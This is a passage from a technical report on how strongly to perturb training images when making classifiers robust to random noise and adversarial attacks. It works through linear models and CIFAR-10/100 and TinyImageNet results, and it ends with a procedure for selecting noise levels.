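| 2 | 2.17 | 2.00 |

Even with no test noise, the best training noise is above zero, because some shrinkage reduces the damage from errors in the weights. When the test noise is strong, matching it in training already supplies most of the shrinkage, so the best training level is only slightly higher than the test level in relative terms. The last column uses 100 times as much data as the middle one, and matching is almost exactly right there.

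Matching adds little error even when it isn't optimal. Its squared error exceeds that of the best training level by V² / [(1 + s)(B + V)]. With B = 1 and V = 0.1, matched training on clean data gives an error of 0.100 instead of 0.091, and at test level 1 it gives 0.325 instead of 0.318. This is a plausible reason why matched models were so close to the best ones at low noise in the measured grids, although those grids are of accuracy, not squared error.

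A linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x gives the same answers when all its weights shrink by the same factor. Its accuracy in this example would therefore be the same at every training level, and only its squared error would change. If the features had different variances, noise would shrink the weights on low-variance features more than the others and could change the predictions. In a neural network, noise can also change the shape of the decision boundary. The example shows why extra noise can help when data are limited, but its numbers are not a guide for image classifiers.

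The model also doesn't explain the half of the measured pattern where the best training noise is below the test noise. Since (1 + s)V/B is never negative, the best training noise in this model is always at or above the test noise.

### Why might less noise be better when the test noise is strong?

Chance may partly explain why training below the test level did best on CIFAR-10, but it is unlikely to explain the two-dimensional results. Several other causes are possible, and the experiments so far don't show which of them are responsible.

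One possible explanation is that the models trained on too few noisy copies of each point. Siedel and colleagues used ten copies per point on the two-dimensional data because more copies did not noticeably improve accuracy, but the check they plotted used training and test noise of 0.001. Matched training did worse than training at a lower level only at 0.015 and above, where the noise boxes of the two classes overlap much more. In these overlaps, a random forest whose trees grow deep enough to fit single points could follow individual noisy copies instead of the local majority. Weaker training noise would put fewer misleading copies there. If this is the cause, training with several hundred copies per point at 0.03 should move the best training level up towards the test level.

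Linear regression gives this idea little support as a general explanation. Suppose that each training point gets a single draw of Gaussian noise, and that the features are independent Gaussian draws too, so they are no longer exactly uncorrelated in the sample. With γ = d/(n − d − 1), the best training variance t then satisfies

1/(1 + t) = [1/(1 + s) − (γ/2)(1 + σ²/B)] / (1 − γ)

This is another original calculation. For γ = 0.1 and σ²/B = 0.1, the best training variance is about 0.16 when the test variance is 0.2, and about 2.23 when the test variance is 2. The best training noise can now fall below the test noise, but this happens when the test noise is weak, the reverse of the measured pattern.

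Limited training time may also explain the difference, since the CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 30 passes. In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early leaves the weights too small. Noise also shrinks the weights, so stopping early lowers the best training level. This effect is again mostly limited to weak noise, because stronger noise makes the weights settle faster in this model. In a deep network, strong noise could well slow learning instead. If so, longer training should raise the best level.

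The network may also lack the capacity to fit strongly noisy images. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the strongest noise lowered accuracy on the training images as much as on the test images, which is consistent with either too little capacity or too little training. Widening the network while keeping the training time long and fixed could help distinguish the two.

Uniform noise in CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates almost always has a Euclidean length within about 2% of 32ε. Before pixel values are clipped, that is about 3.4 at level 0.106 and 4.8 at level 0.15. A network trained at 0.106 is therefore almost never trained on noise as long as the test noise at 0.15, yet its average accuracy at 0.15 was slightly higher than that of networks trained at that level. It must have carried over what it learned from shorter perturbations to longer ones, and any explanation for the CIFAR-10 results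 has to account for this.

### Worst-case perturbations in a linear classifier

An attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights, so the penalty differs from that of random noise. For a linear classifier, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is the FGSM step, which lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The effects of an FGSM step add up across coordinates, whereas those of random noise mostly cancel.

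Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, give the resulting accuracy for two Gaussian classes. If the classes have means μ and −μ and identity covariance, the accuracy under the worst attack of level ε is

Φ( (μ·w − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. Setting ε to zero gives the clean accuracy.

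With unlimited data, the best weights for a given ε are the class means with every coordinate moved towards zero by ε:

wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)

Any loss that falls as the score of the right class rises gives the same direction. In this setting, a random-noise penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor, but the ℓ∞ attack removes weak features altogether.

Suppose that μ has one coordinate of 1 and 400 coordinates of 0.1. The next table gives accuracies from the formula, in per cent. This example is also an original calculation, and it satisfies all the conditions for matching.

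| Test level | Trained at 0 | Trained at 0.05 | Trained at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **98.7** | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| 0.05 | 90.6 | **91.6** | 82.9 |
| 0.1 | 65.6 | 73.2 | **81.6** |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 18.4 | **78.8** |

Together, the 400 weak features contribute 4 to |μ|², while the strong feature contributes 1. But an attack of 0.2 can push the average of each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, so that it points to the wrong class. Training at 0.05 halves the weights on the weak features, which barely lowers clean accuracy but gives little protection against an attack of 0.2. Training at 0.1 reduces these weights to zero, which lowers clean accuracy by another 14 points but raises accuracy under the strongest attack by 60.

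Matching necessarily gives the best result in every row, but other training levels can do equally well. At training levels from 0.1 to just below 1, only the strong feature has a nonzero weight, and the size of a single weight doesn't affect the predictions. At test level 0.2, training at 0.1 or 0.8 therefore gives the same 78.8% as training at 0.2. At training levels of 1 and above, every weight is zero and the classifier no longer works.

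Real features have many strengths and don't fall into two groups, so the ranges of training levels where nothing changes would be shorter or absent. A small increase in the training level may still change little in one range and a lot in another, depending on which features it removes.

### Adversarial training with a limited sample

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi keep the two Gaussian classes and the linear classifier but drop the assumption of unlimited data. They let the number of samples n and dimensions d grow at a fixed ratio n/d. In that limit, a small set of equations predicts the trained classifier's accuracy. Simulations with 400 dimensions, averaged over 100 trials, closely matched these predictions.

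Their theory can treat the training level and the test level separately, because the training level determines the weights and the test level appears only in the formula for accuracy under attack. They conclude that the training level that gives the highest robust accuracy generally differs from the attacker's level, and that this best level depends on n/d and the norm in a complicated way.

In their example, the attacker's level is 0.3 in scaled units, and the best training level falls as the number of samples per dimension rises. This matches the regression example, where smaller samples also needed more perturbation. They describe the attack as ℓ∞ in the text but as ℓ1 in the plot's caption, so it is unclear which norm the curves show. They do not offer a simple rule for finding the best level.

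The case with no attacker at test time is clearer. In ℓ∞ training, the effect of the training level on clean accuracy depends on whether the training data are robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training point right even under attack at the training level. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi generally expect this when there are few samples per dimension (low n/d) or the training level is low. While the data are robustly separable, raising the training level lowers clean accuracy. Once they are not, raising it further increases clean accuracy for a while and then lowers it again. When there are enough samples for this rise to occur, the best training level for clean data is above zero, and it gets smaller as n/d grows. With half as many samples as dimensions, the data stayed robustly separable at every training level plotted.

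Limiting the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the perturbation gives a different result. As long as the data are robustly separable, ℓ2 adversarial training has no effect on clean accuracy. It changes the size of the weights but not their direction, so every training level in that range gives the same predictions, and a mismatch with the test level does no harm. Outside that range, a higher ℓ2 training level improved clean accuracy in every example studied. Results on the best ℓ2 training level therefore don't automatically apply to ℓ∞.

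Other theoretical work also treats the two levels as separate quantities. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, use different symbols for the training and test levels and add a ridge penalty to the adversarial loss. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) treats the training level as a tuning parameter and chooses it jointly with the strength of the ridge penalty to minimise the error, including for ℓ∞ training. The training level and the ridge penalty both restrain the weights, so changing the penalty can change the best training level even if the attacker stays the same.

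### Can adversarial training make robustness worse?

With few samples, matched adversarial training can be worse than no adversarial training. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* proves this for a linear classifier under special conditions. The first coordinate of every input is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, so it determines the label. The other d − 1 coordinates are pure Gaussian noise with variance σ². There are fewer samples than noise coordinates, and the attack can change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2.

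An ideal classifier would use only the first coordinate and resist every such attack. But there are so many noise coordinates that a classifier can also separate the training points using chance patterns in the noise. The theorem concerns the max-margin classifier, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the closest training point. Gradient descent on a standard loss eventually approaches this classifier.

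The effect of adversarial training follows from the distances. Moving the training points towards the boundary by ε_train reduces the useful distance in the first coordinate from r/2 to r/2 − ε_train. The accidental distance in the noise coordinates stays at roughly σ√((d − 1)/n). The max-margin classifier weights the two sources in proportion to these distances, so a larger training level makes it rely less on the only useful feature. The error under attack is roughly

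Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / (σ²√((d − 1)/n)) )

This rises with ε_train for every allowed test level, including zero, so the best training level is zero for all of them.

The paper's simulation uses 1,000 dimensions, 50 samples and r = 12. With these values, plus σ = 1 and a test level of 4, the formula gives an error of about 0.4% after standard training, 4% after training at level 2, and 18% after matched training. (These percentages are this report's own calculation, using an approximate formula.) Adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to changes in the first coordinate, but the increase in ordinary error outweighs this gain. When there are extremely many more dimensions than samples, the difference shrinks again because standard training also fails.

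The proof also covers small ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total change over all coordinates and can put all of it on the useful one, but it doesn't cover ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ∞ attack can change every coordinate at once, so training against it also penalizes the weights of the 999 useless coordinates. In this setting that penalty could help the classifier ignore them, so the theorem is not evidence that matched ℓ∞ training does harm.

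The same effect appeared on images when the attack removed information about the object. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training against black masks of 2 by 2 pixels gave a higher error under attack than standard training, but with enough images it gave a lower one. The paper also reports harm from adversarial training with few samples on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto other backgrounds, where the attacks blurred the bird or changed its brightness. The learning rate and weight penalty were tuned separately for each experiment to minimise the error under attack, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the harm.

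### When does adversarial training stop resembling ordinary training?

The training level also affects how difficult training is. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, look for a critical level below which adversarial training behaves much like ordinary training and above which it behaves differently. This matters for the assumptions of unlimited data and exact optimisation, because results that hold for ordinary training may fail above the critical level.

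For linear regression with ℓ2 attacks, they prove that the critical level is of order √(d/n). Far below this level, the weights follow nearly the same path as in ordinary training. Far above it, they end up measurably different when n is much larger than d, and shrink towards zero when d is a substantial share of n. When the label noise has variance 1, √(d/n) is also the typical size of the total error in the weights, which was √V in the regression example. Roughly speaking, an attack has little effect on training when it is small compared with the uncertainty that the sample leaves about the weights.

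Deep networks have no such formula, so Xing and colleagues use a substitute. They measure an ordinary network's loss on clean test images, and define the critical level as the largest training level at which adversarial training can reduce the loss on its attacked training images to that value. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's test loss was 0.184. The adversarial training loss was 0.180 at level 0.5/255 and 0.215 at 1/255, so they put the critical level at about 0.5/255. The table compares their ℓ∞ results with the levels researchers usually choose.

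| Dataset | Training images | Critical level | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 3.3/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.5/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | 4.0/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1.0/255 | 8/255 |
| SVHN | 50,000 | 4.9/255 | 8/255 |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 48/255 | about 77/255 |

The usual level is above the critical one in every row, by a factor of 16 for the full CIFAR-10 dataset. More training images lower the critical level, but Xing and colleagues explain that this isn't an argument against collecting data. Although a larger sample makes the difference between ordinary and adversarial training easier to detect, it also helps adversarial training reach the right solution.

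Their CIFAR-10 results also show that generalisation gets worse as the level rises. Without attacks, the network was 97.4% accurate on training images and 94.1% on test images, a gap of 3.4 points. With matched attacks of 2/255, the figures were 87.2% and 81.0%, a gap of 6.2 points. With the same number of training images each time, the average loss over them became a worse estimate of the expected loss as the perturbations grew.

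Optimisation can also become unreliable. Training with the one-step FGSM attack suffered catastrophic overfitting at training levels of 8/255 and above with all 50,000 images, and at 12/255 and above with 10,000 images. Both thresholds are well above the corresponding critical levels, although the experiment tried only six training levels between 1/255 and 16/255.

The critical level depended somewhat on network design. On MNIST, it was 26/255 for a network with one layer of 16 hidden units, compared with 48/255 for one with 128. On CIFAR-10, a different network type, WideResNet-34, reached 1.1/255, but making it ten times wider did not raise the level. The modified training losses TRADES and MART gave 0.7/255 and 0.8/255. None of these changes brought the critical level for CIFAR-10 close to 8/255.

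Xing and colleagues say the critical level is a diagnostic, not a rule for choosing the training level. A network trained at 0.5/255 may be easy to train because it hardly differs from an ordinary network, but it could still fail against an attack of 8/255. When the training level is far above the critical one, they suggest larger networks or more data, including synthetic images. They apply the idea only to adversarial training. Random noise lands in all directions around an input, so on average it disturbs training much less than an attack of the same level.

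## How should training noise be scaled to the dataset and the expected noise?

No known formula gives the best training noise level from the dataset alone. The distance between classes failed as a guide on both datasets in the Siedel grids, where the best training level for clean accuracy was 1.7 times half that distance on one and about a tenth of it on the other. Image size helps convert one measure of noise into another, but it doesn't determine the training level. Practitioners have to train at several levels and compare the results on held-out data. The right choice depends on how well they know the test noise and how much clean accuracy they are willing to give up.

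### Class separation distance

Some researchers had argued that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict. One possible reason is that images of different classes lie too close together, so Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close they are in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They prove that if the class separation distance is 2r, some classifier gets every data point right under every perturbation of level r.

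The proof uses a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class. If we change a picture of a dog by at most r, it is still within r of the original dog picture. Every cat picture is at least 2r from the original, so it is at least r from the changed picture. The nearest class is therefore still "dog", except for a possible tie at exactly r.

The table gives their ℓ∞ distances on the 0 to 1 scale. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

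| Dataset | Usual test level | Separation within training set | Half of that | Separation of test from training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

Half the separation exceeds the usual test level in every row, by a factor of 1.5 on SVHN and 18 on Restricted ImageNet. On MNIST it also exceeds 0.3, the higher level that many other experiments use. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in these datasets.

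The theorem covers every image that could occur, but the distances are measured on finite samples, and adding images can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Yang and colleagues accept this, but point out that the test images are also far from training images of other classes, so very close pairs must be rare.

Training can also fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. Under attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from the same paper correctly classified 93% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images, so most of the protection it learned did not carry over to new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap. On SVHN, it raised adversarial accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9% and clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1%.

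### Why half the separation is a poor training level

In 2022, Siedel and colleagues used half the separation as a test noise level. A perfect classifier would lose no accuracy at that level, so they interpret any loss as avoidable. This is a sensible way to compare classifiers on one dataset.

Half the separation works badly as a training noise level. On Siedel and colleagues' two-dimensional data it is 0.004, but training at 0.007 gave the best clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.106 and the best level was 0.01, although the gain there was too small to confirm. Training at 0.106 would have lost 5.6 points of clean accuracy. Siedel and colleagues also saw no sudden change in accuracy on either dataset as the test noise passed half the separation, and they conclude that the distance could not guide them to the best training level.

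The minimum depends on a single pair of points, so a few images can change it greatly. SVHN contains one picture twice with different labels, which makes its separation zero. When Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one very noisy picture, three of 73,257 images, the separation rose to 0.094. A rule that sets the training level at half the separation would have raised that level from 0 to 0.047. Siedel and colleagues suspect that most points in their two-dimensional data are much further from the other class than the closest pair is, which would explain why the best level there was higher. A low percentile of the distances would be more stable than the minimum, but neither paper tests one as a training level.

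The other problem is specific to random noise. Above half the separation, noise boxes of different classes can overlap, but the chance that a noisy input lands in the overlap depends on every coordinate. If two points differ by Δᵢ in coordinate i, the share of noisy copies of one point that fall into the other's box is

Π (1 − |Δᵢ| / 2ε)

with a share of zero if any |Δᵢ| is 2ε or more. In two dimensions, with ε = 0.007 and a difference of 0.008 in both coordinates, the share is 18%. Now take two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.02 on average over 3,072 coordinates, with noise of level 0.15. Even if the boxes overlap, the share is below 10⁻⁸⁸. (This ignores clipping, and neither paper makes the calculation.)

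Random noise on images almost never makes two training images indistinguishable, even well above half the separation. The separation does limit worst-case perturbations, because an attacker can aim for the region where the noise ranges of two images overlap. For random noise on CIFAR-10, the best training noise level must be low for some other reason. Siedel and colleagues suspect that high-dimensional data are hard to learn under such strong noise.

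### Image size and the length of the noise

The length of about 32ε for uniform noise on CIFAR-10 is one case of a general rule. A square colour image with side s has 3s² coordinates, each with a noise variance of ε²/3, so the expected squared Euclidean length of the noise is

3s² · ε²/3 = s²ε²

and the length itself is about s·ε. A greyscale image has a third as many coordinates, so its noise has length sε/√3. Clipping pixel values to the valid range shortens the noise a little.

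The rule agrees fairly well with the noise levels that Siedel and colleagues chose by hand in their 2023 study of random p-norm noise. They wanted each kind of noise to lower an ordinary network's accuracy by a clear and comparable amount. Some of their noise was bounded in ℓ∞ norm and some in ℓ2 norm. In this many dimensions, noise drawn from an ℓ2 ball almost always has nearly the maximum ℓ2 norm. TinyImageNet photographs are 64 by 64 pixels.

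| Noise | ℓ∞ level | Side × level | ℓ2 length they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, strongest test noise | 0.15 | 4.8 | 5 |
| TinyImageNet, strongest test noise | 0.30 | 19.2 | 20 |
| CIFAR, top of the milder training mix | 0.04 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| TinyImageNet, top of the milder training mix | 0.06 | 3.8 | 4 |
| CIFAR, weakest test noise | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| TinyImageNet, weakest test noise | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.5 |

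The agreement is close at the top of each range and loose at the bottom, and it holds only within a dataset. TinyImageNet images are twice as wide and high as CIFAR images, so keeping the length of the strongest noise fixed would have halved ε. Siedel and colleagues instead doubled ε, which made the noise four times as long. Keeping the length fixed would therefore have been the wrong way to transfer a noise level from small images to larger ones.

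Averaging over neighbouring pixels may explain why. If a network averages each 2×2 block of a 64×64 image, the standard deviation of independent noise falls by half. Noise of level 0.30 then does about as much damage as noise of level 0.15 on a 32×32 image. This can't be a general rule either, since it would give 224×224 images a level above 1, which is more than the whole range of pixel values. The two datasets also differ in their classes.

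Noise of equal length didn't always have an equal effect in training. On CIFAR-100, a network trained on ℓ2 noise of length 1 had a clean error of 24.8%, and one trained on ℓ∞ noise of level 0.02, with a length of about 0.64, had 25.1%. At ℓ2 length 2.5 and ℓ∞ level 0.04, with a length of about 1.3, the clean errors were 29.0% and 28.9%. The ℓ∞ noise therefore led to about the same clean error as ℓ2 noise 1.6 to 2 times as long. This is odd because a network sums over many coordinates, and those sums should be nearly Gaussian for both kinds of noise, with a variance that depends on the length. The cause is unclear, and s·ε is safer for converting noise sizes than for predicting accuracy.

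### Single levels and mixtures

The same study is the main source on whether to train at one level or several. Siedel and colleagues trained three types of convolutional network (WideResNet, DenseNet and ResNeXt) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For some networks they used one kind of noise at one maximum level. For others they picked a kind and a level at random for every eight images, from one of three mixes:

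- The full mix has nine kinds of noise with ten levels each, and its ℓ∞ levels on CIFAR run from 0.005 to 0.15.
- The three-norm mix has the same range of levels but only ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise. (ℓ0 noise sets a share of the coordinates to 0 or 1, like salt and pepper.)
- The milder mix has all nine kinds but only the five lowest levels of each. Its ℓ∞ levels run from 0.005 to 0.04 on CIFAR and from 0.01 to 0.06 on TinyImageNet.

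The next table gives the DenseNet's error rates on CIFAR-100 in per cent. The random noise column averages over all nine kinds of noise at ten levels each. The last column covers 15 corruptions other than pixel noise.

| Training noise | Clean images | Random noise | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.21 | 53.70 | 46.19 |
| ℓ∞, level 0.02 | 25.05 | 43.79 | 45.47 |
| ℓ∞, level 0.04 | 28.89 | 37.41 | 47.04 |
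| Full mix | 27.51 | 29.67 | 41.85 |
| Three-norm mix | 26.04 | 28.38 | 41.75 |
| Milder mix | 24.60 | 29.88 | 41.73 |

Doubling the ℓ∞ level of the training noise from 0.02 to 0.04 reduced the error under random noise by 6.4 points and raised the clean error by 3.8 points. On the other corruptions, the network did slightly better at 0.02 than one trained without noise but worse at 0.04, which a developer who tests only on noise would miss.

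All three mixes did far better under noise than either single ℓ∞ level. The milder mix also had a lower clean error, and its ℓ∞ levels stop at 0.04, so its advantage can't come from stronger ℓ∞ noise. It could still come from the variety of noise types. For instance, the test average includes ℓ0 noise, and only ℓ0 training protected well against that. The study didn't train any network on ℓ∞ noise alone at several levels, so it can't isolate the benefit of mixing levels.

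Averaged over networks and datasets, training on ℓ0.5 noise protected better against ℓ∞ noise than training on ℓ∞ noise did. ℓ0.5 noise changes a few coordinates a lot and most very little. Siedel and colleagues set the strength of each noise type by hand, so the ℓ0.5 noise may have done better only because they chose its strength better.

The ranking on TinyImageNet was similar, but the effects were smaller. On average over the three networks, training on ℓ∞ noise of level 0.04 raised the clean error by 0.8 points and the error on other corruptions by 2.2. The milder mix lowered them by 0.1 and 0.8 points, and cut the error under random noise by 12.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the single level.

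The best amount of noise also depends on the rest of the training method. TrivialAugment, which applies a random transformation such as a rotation or colour change to each image, lowered the DenseNet's clean error on CIFAR-100 to 20.0%. Adding the milder mix raised it to 21.9% and the error on other corruptions from 33.3% to 37.8%, even though the same mix had reduced that error in plain training. Siedel and colleagues call for calibrating the mixes precisely and suggest repeating runs. Their tables give no intervals, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

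### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies deal with choosing noise levels, but mostly for noise inside the network or for tasks other than classification.

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), which studies noise on a network's internal parameters, provides the clearest case for training with more noise than the test level. At every test level, training with stronger noise gave the best accuracy, and the advantage grew as test noise increased. Training with weaker noise never beat matching the test level. This is the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern for strong input noise, so a rule for noise in one place in the network may not hold for another.

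In *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) studied Gaussian noise on the signals between layers, which occurs in analog computer chips. They report that matched training is typically best when the noise is known, but that accuracy falls when the noise drifts from the training level. To address this, they draw a new noise level for each training image. The draws have a mean of 0.45 times the expected level and a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 times the expected level, so fewer than one in ten exceeds it.

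To choose these settings, Wang, Borras and colleagues keep only those that are at least as accurate as matched training at the expected noise level, then take the one with the highest accuracy over the whole range of noise. They score that accuracy as a share of what a separately matched network would reach at each level. On CIFAR-10, varying the noise instead of fixing it raised the score from 65.0% to 93.4% for an expected level of 0.7, but only from 37.9% to 43.2% for an expected level of 0.1. Their results don't quite support their assumption that matched training is the upper limit at each level, because at two expected levels, varying the noise beat matched training at that same level by about one point.

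There is more theory for denoising, the task of recovering a clean signal from a noisy one. *Precise Performance of Linear Denoisers in the Proportional Regime* (2026) finds that the best training noise for a linear denoiser generally differs from the test noise, even when both are equally strong in all directions. It also gives an algorithm that approximates the best training noise from the data and the test noise. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) varies the noise level during training while keeping the test level fixed. On images of the digits 0 and 1, the best schedule raised the noise at first and then gradually lowered it. Its squared error was up to 40% lower than with constant training noise matched to the test level. Neither result gives a training noise level for an image classifier.

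Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) report in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* that the timing of noise matters for classifiers too. They added noise to the whole training set for one pass after every few clean passes. On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise on this schedule lowered the clean error from 25.7% to 24.9% and the average error on common corruptions from 52.6% to 47.5%. The standard errors are about 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the improvement on corruptions is clear, but the improvement on clean images is less certain.

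They also limited how far each noisy step could change the weights, to 0.4 times the size of recent clean steps. Raising the factor to 2.0 increased the clean error to 26.9% and reduced the corruption error to 43.5%. More frequent noisy passes had a similar effect. Both settings work like a second noise level, so two experiments with the same ε can differ a lot if one adds noise to every image and the other only occasionally. The best type of noise also depended on the network. Wiemann and colleagues found that salt-and-pepper noise suited a convolutional network on ImageNet, while Gaussian noise suited a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

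### A selection procedure

Without a formula, the most dependable way to choose the training noise is to run a small version of the train–test grid. The steps below combine the findings so far, but no study has tested them together.

1. List the test levels that matter and give each a weight pₖ, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Choose candidate training levels. If the test level is known, 0, 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1.4 and 2 times that level cover the region where the best CIFAR-10 levels were.
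3. Decide on a weight w for clean accuracy before looking at any results.
4. Train several networks at each candidate level and measure their accuracy A(ε_train, ε_test) on validation images, which must be separate from both the training and the test images.
5. Pick the training level with the highest score:

w · A(ε_train, 0) + (1 − w) · Σ pₖ A(ε_train, εₖ)

6. Measure the chosen networks once on the test images.

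With five networks per noise level and the standard deviation of about 0.7 points seen on CIFAR-10, a gap of less than about 0.9 points between two levels could be due to chance. When the gap is that small, the lower level is usually the better choice for the sake of clean accuracy.

Camera noise is rarely uniform, so its level must be estimated. Repeated photographs of a still scene give the standard deviation σ of each pixel value. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation has a level of √3·σ. Adding the recorded noise itself to the validation images is even better.

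The Siedel grid for CIFAR-10 illustrates the choice, though this is not a proper selection because the accuracies come from test images. If the test noise is known to be 0.106, training at 0.07 scores best for any weight on clean accuracy up to about 0.72. The best training level is 0.05 for weights from there to about 0.92, and 0.02 or lower above that. The exact weight therefore hardly matters in this case unless clean images are much more important than noisy ones. Training at the matched level of 0.106 is never best, because the networks trained at 0.07 are more accurate on clean images and equally accurate under the noise.

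Suppose the best estimate is 0.07, but the true level could equally well be 0.03 or 0.15. If only accuracy under noise counts, training at 0.106 has the highest average, 86.6%, against 85.4% for training at 0.07. If clean accuracy gets half the weight, 0.07 scores higher, 87.0 to 86.3. The rule that Wang, Borras and colleagues use also selects 0.07, because only 0.05 and 0.07 do at least as well as matched training at the expected level, and 0.07 has the better average over the three possible levels. An uncertain estimate is therefore a reason to train above it only if clean accuracy has a low enough weight.

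When the test noise is unknown, the weights pₖ are guesses, and a limit on the loss of clean accuracy is easier to justify. Testing an ordinary network at increasing noise levels shows where its accuracy starts to fall, which gives a scale for the training noise without any new training. In both Siedel grids, clean accuracy was highest when training used a noise level that lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. That could be a coincidence, but it gives a starting point for the lowest candidate. Higher candidates can go up to the level where the ordinary network loses a third of its accuracy, which is about 0.106 on CIFAR-10.

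The next step is to take the highest training level within the limit. If the limit on CIFAR-10 is a loss of one point of clean accuracy, that level is 0.03, and accuracy under noise of 0.106 rises from 59.3% without training noise to 74.1%. A limit of 1.5 points allows a level of 0.05, which raises accuracy under the same noise to 83.8%. Losing the extra half point is probably justified if strong noise is at all likely. The candidates should also include a mix of noise types and levels, since the milder mix did well, and could include methods that set a separate level for each training image.

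If the unknown disturbance might be blur, fog or compression, the validation set should include those too, since training with ℓ∞ noise at 0.04 made models worse at handling them on CIFAR-100. Other kinds of augmentation may then help more than a better noise level. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) trained on computer-generated images, changed their artistic style, and reached 74.9% accuracy on a corrupted version of CIFAR-100. In the 2023 study, the DenseNet with the three-norm mix got 60.7% on a similar set of corruptions, though differences in networks and training account for some of the gap.

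## Does training on random noise protect against worst-case perturbations?

Training on random noise protects only slightly against worst-case perturbations. It can move a network's decision boundary a little further from the data, but an attack at the same ε is so much stronger than random noise that most networks trained this way still fail. Training on attacks protects against random noise better than training on noise protects against attacks. Noise becomes more useful against attacks if the defender also adds it at prediction time and takes a vote over the resulting predictions, although this gives only weak guarantees against ℓ∞ attacks on large images.

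### Why the same ε means different things

An ℓ∞ attack shifts a linear score w·x by ε‖w‖₁. The effects of uniform noise mostly cancel across coordinates, leaving a standard deviation of ε|w|/√3, where |w| is the Euclidean length of w. In the two-Gaussian example, with w = μ and ε = 0.2, the mean score is 5. The attack shifts the score by 8.2, which lowers accuracy from 98.73% to 7.6%. The noise changes the score with a standard deviation of 0.26, which lowers accuracy to 98.68%.

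The ratio of the two shifts is √3‖w‖₁/|w|. It is largest when all the weights have the same size, where it equals √(3d) for d coordinates, or 96 on CIFAR-10. To match an attack at 8/255 in that case, the noise would need a level of about 3, three times the whole range of pixel values.

Stronger training noise wouldn't change the predictions in the two-Gaussian example, but it can change a neural network's predictions, so experiments are needed to measure how much protection carries over.

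### Networks trained on strong uniform noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, split CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes and trained a convolutional network on each pair. Their attack moves the image in a straight line along the gradient of the loss, tries 256 distances up to a Euclidean length of 5, and records the shortest one that changes the network's answer. The attack therefore has no fixed ℓ∞ level. Its maximum length of 5 is well above that of an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, which has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74.

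For nine of the pairs, they also trained networks with uniform noise at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The table shows these networks' test results, averaged over the nine pairs.

| Training level | Clean accuracy (%) | Correct images that the attack breaks (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Mean length of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 9.4 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 92.3 | 94.2 | 5.4 | 0.51 |
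| 0.5 | 88.6 | 93.3 | 6.0 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 84.1 | 90.2 | 7.8 | 1.01 |

On average, no level of training noise made the networks more accurate under attack. Noise of level 1.0 can turn a black pixel white, and training on it lowered clean accuracy by nine percentage points. Results varied a lot between pairs of classes, with one network trained per pair and setting. At level 1.0, the share of correctly classified images that the attack caused the network to misclassify fell from 78% to 62% for ships and trucks but rose from 86% to 99% for cars and birds.

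As the training noise rises from 0.1 to 1.0, the average successful attack requires a slightly larger perturbation. Sutton and colleagues warn that this could be due to the loss of accuracy rather than greater robustness. Images near the decision boundary are the easiest to attack, and a less accurate network misclassifies more of them before any attack, so the average excludes them.

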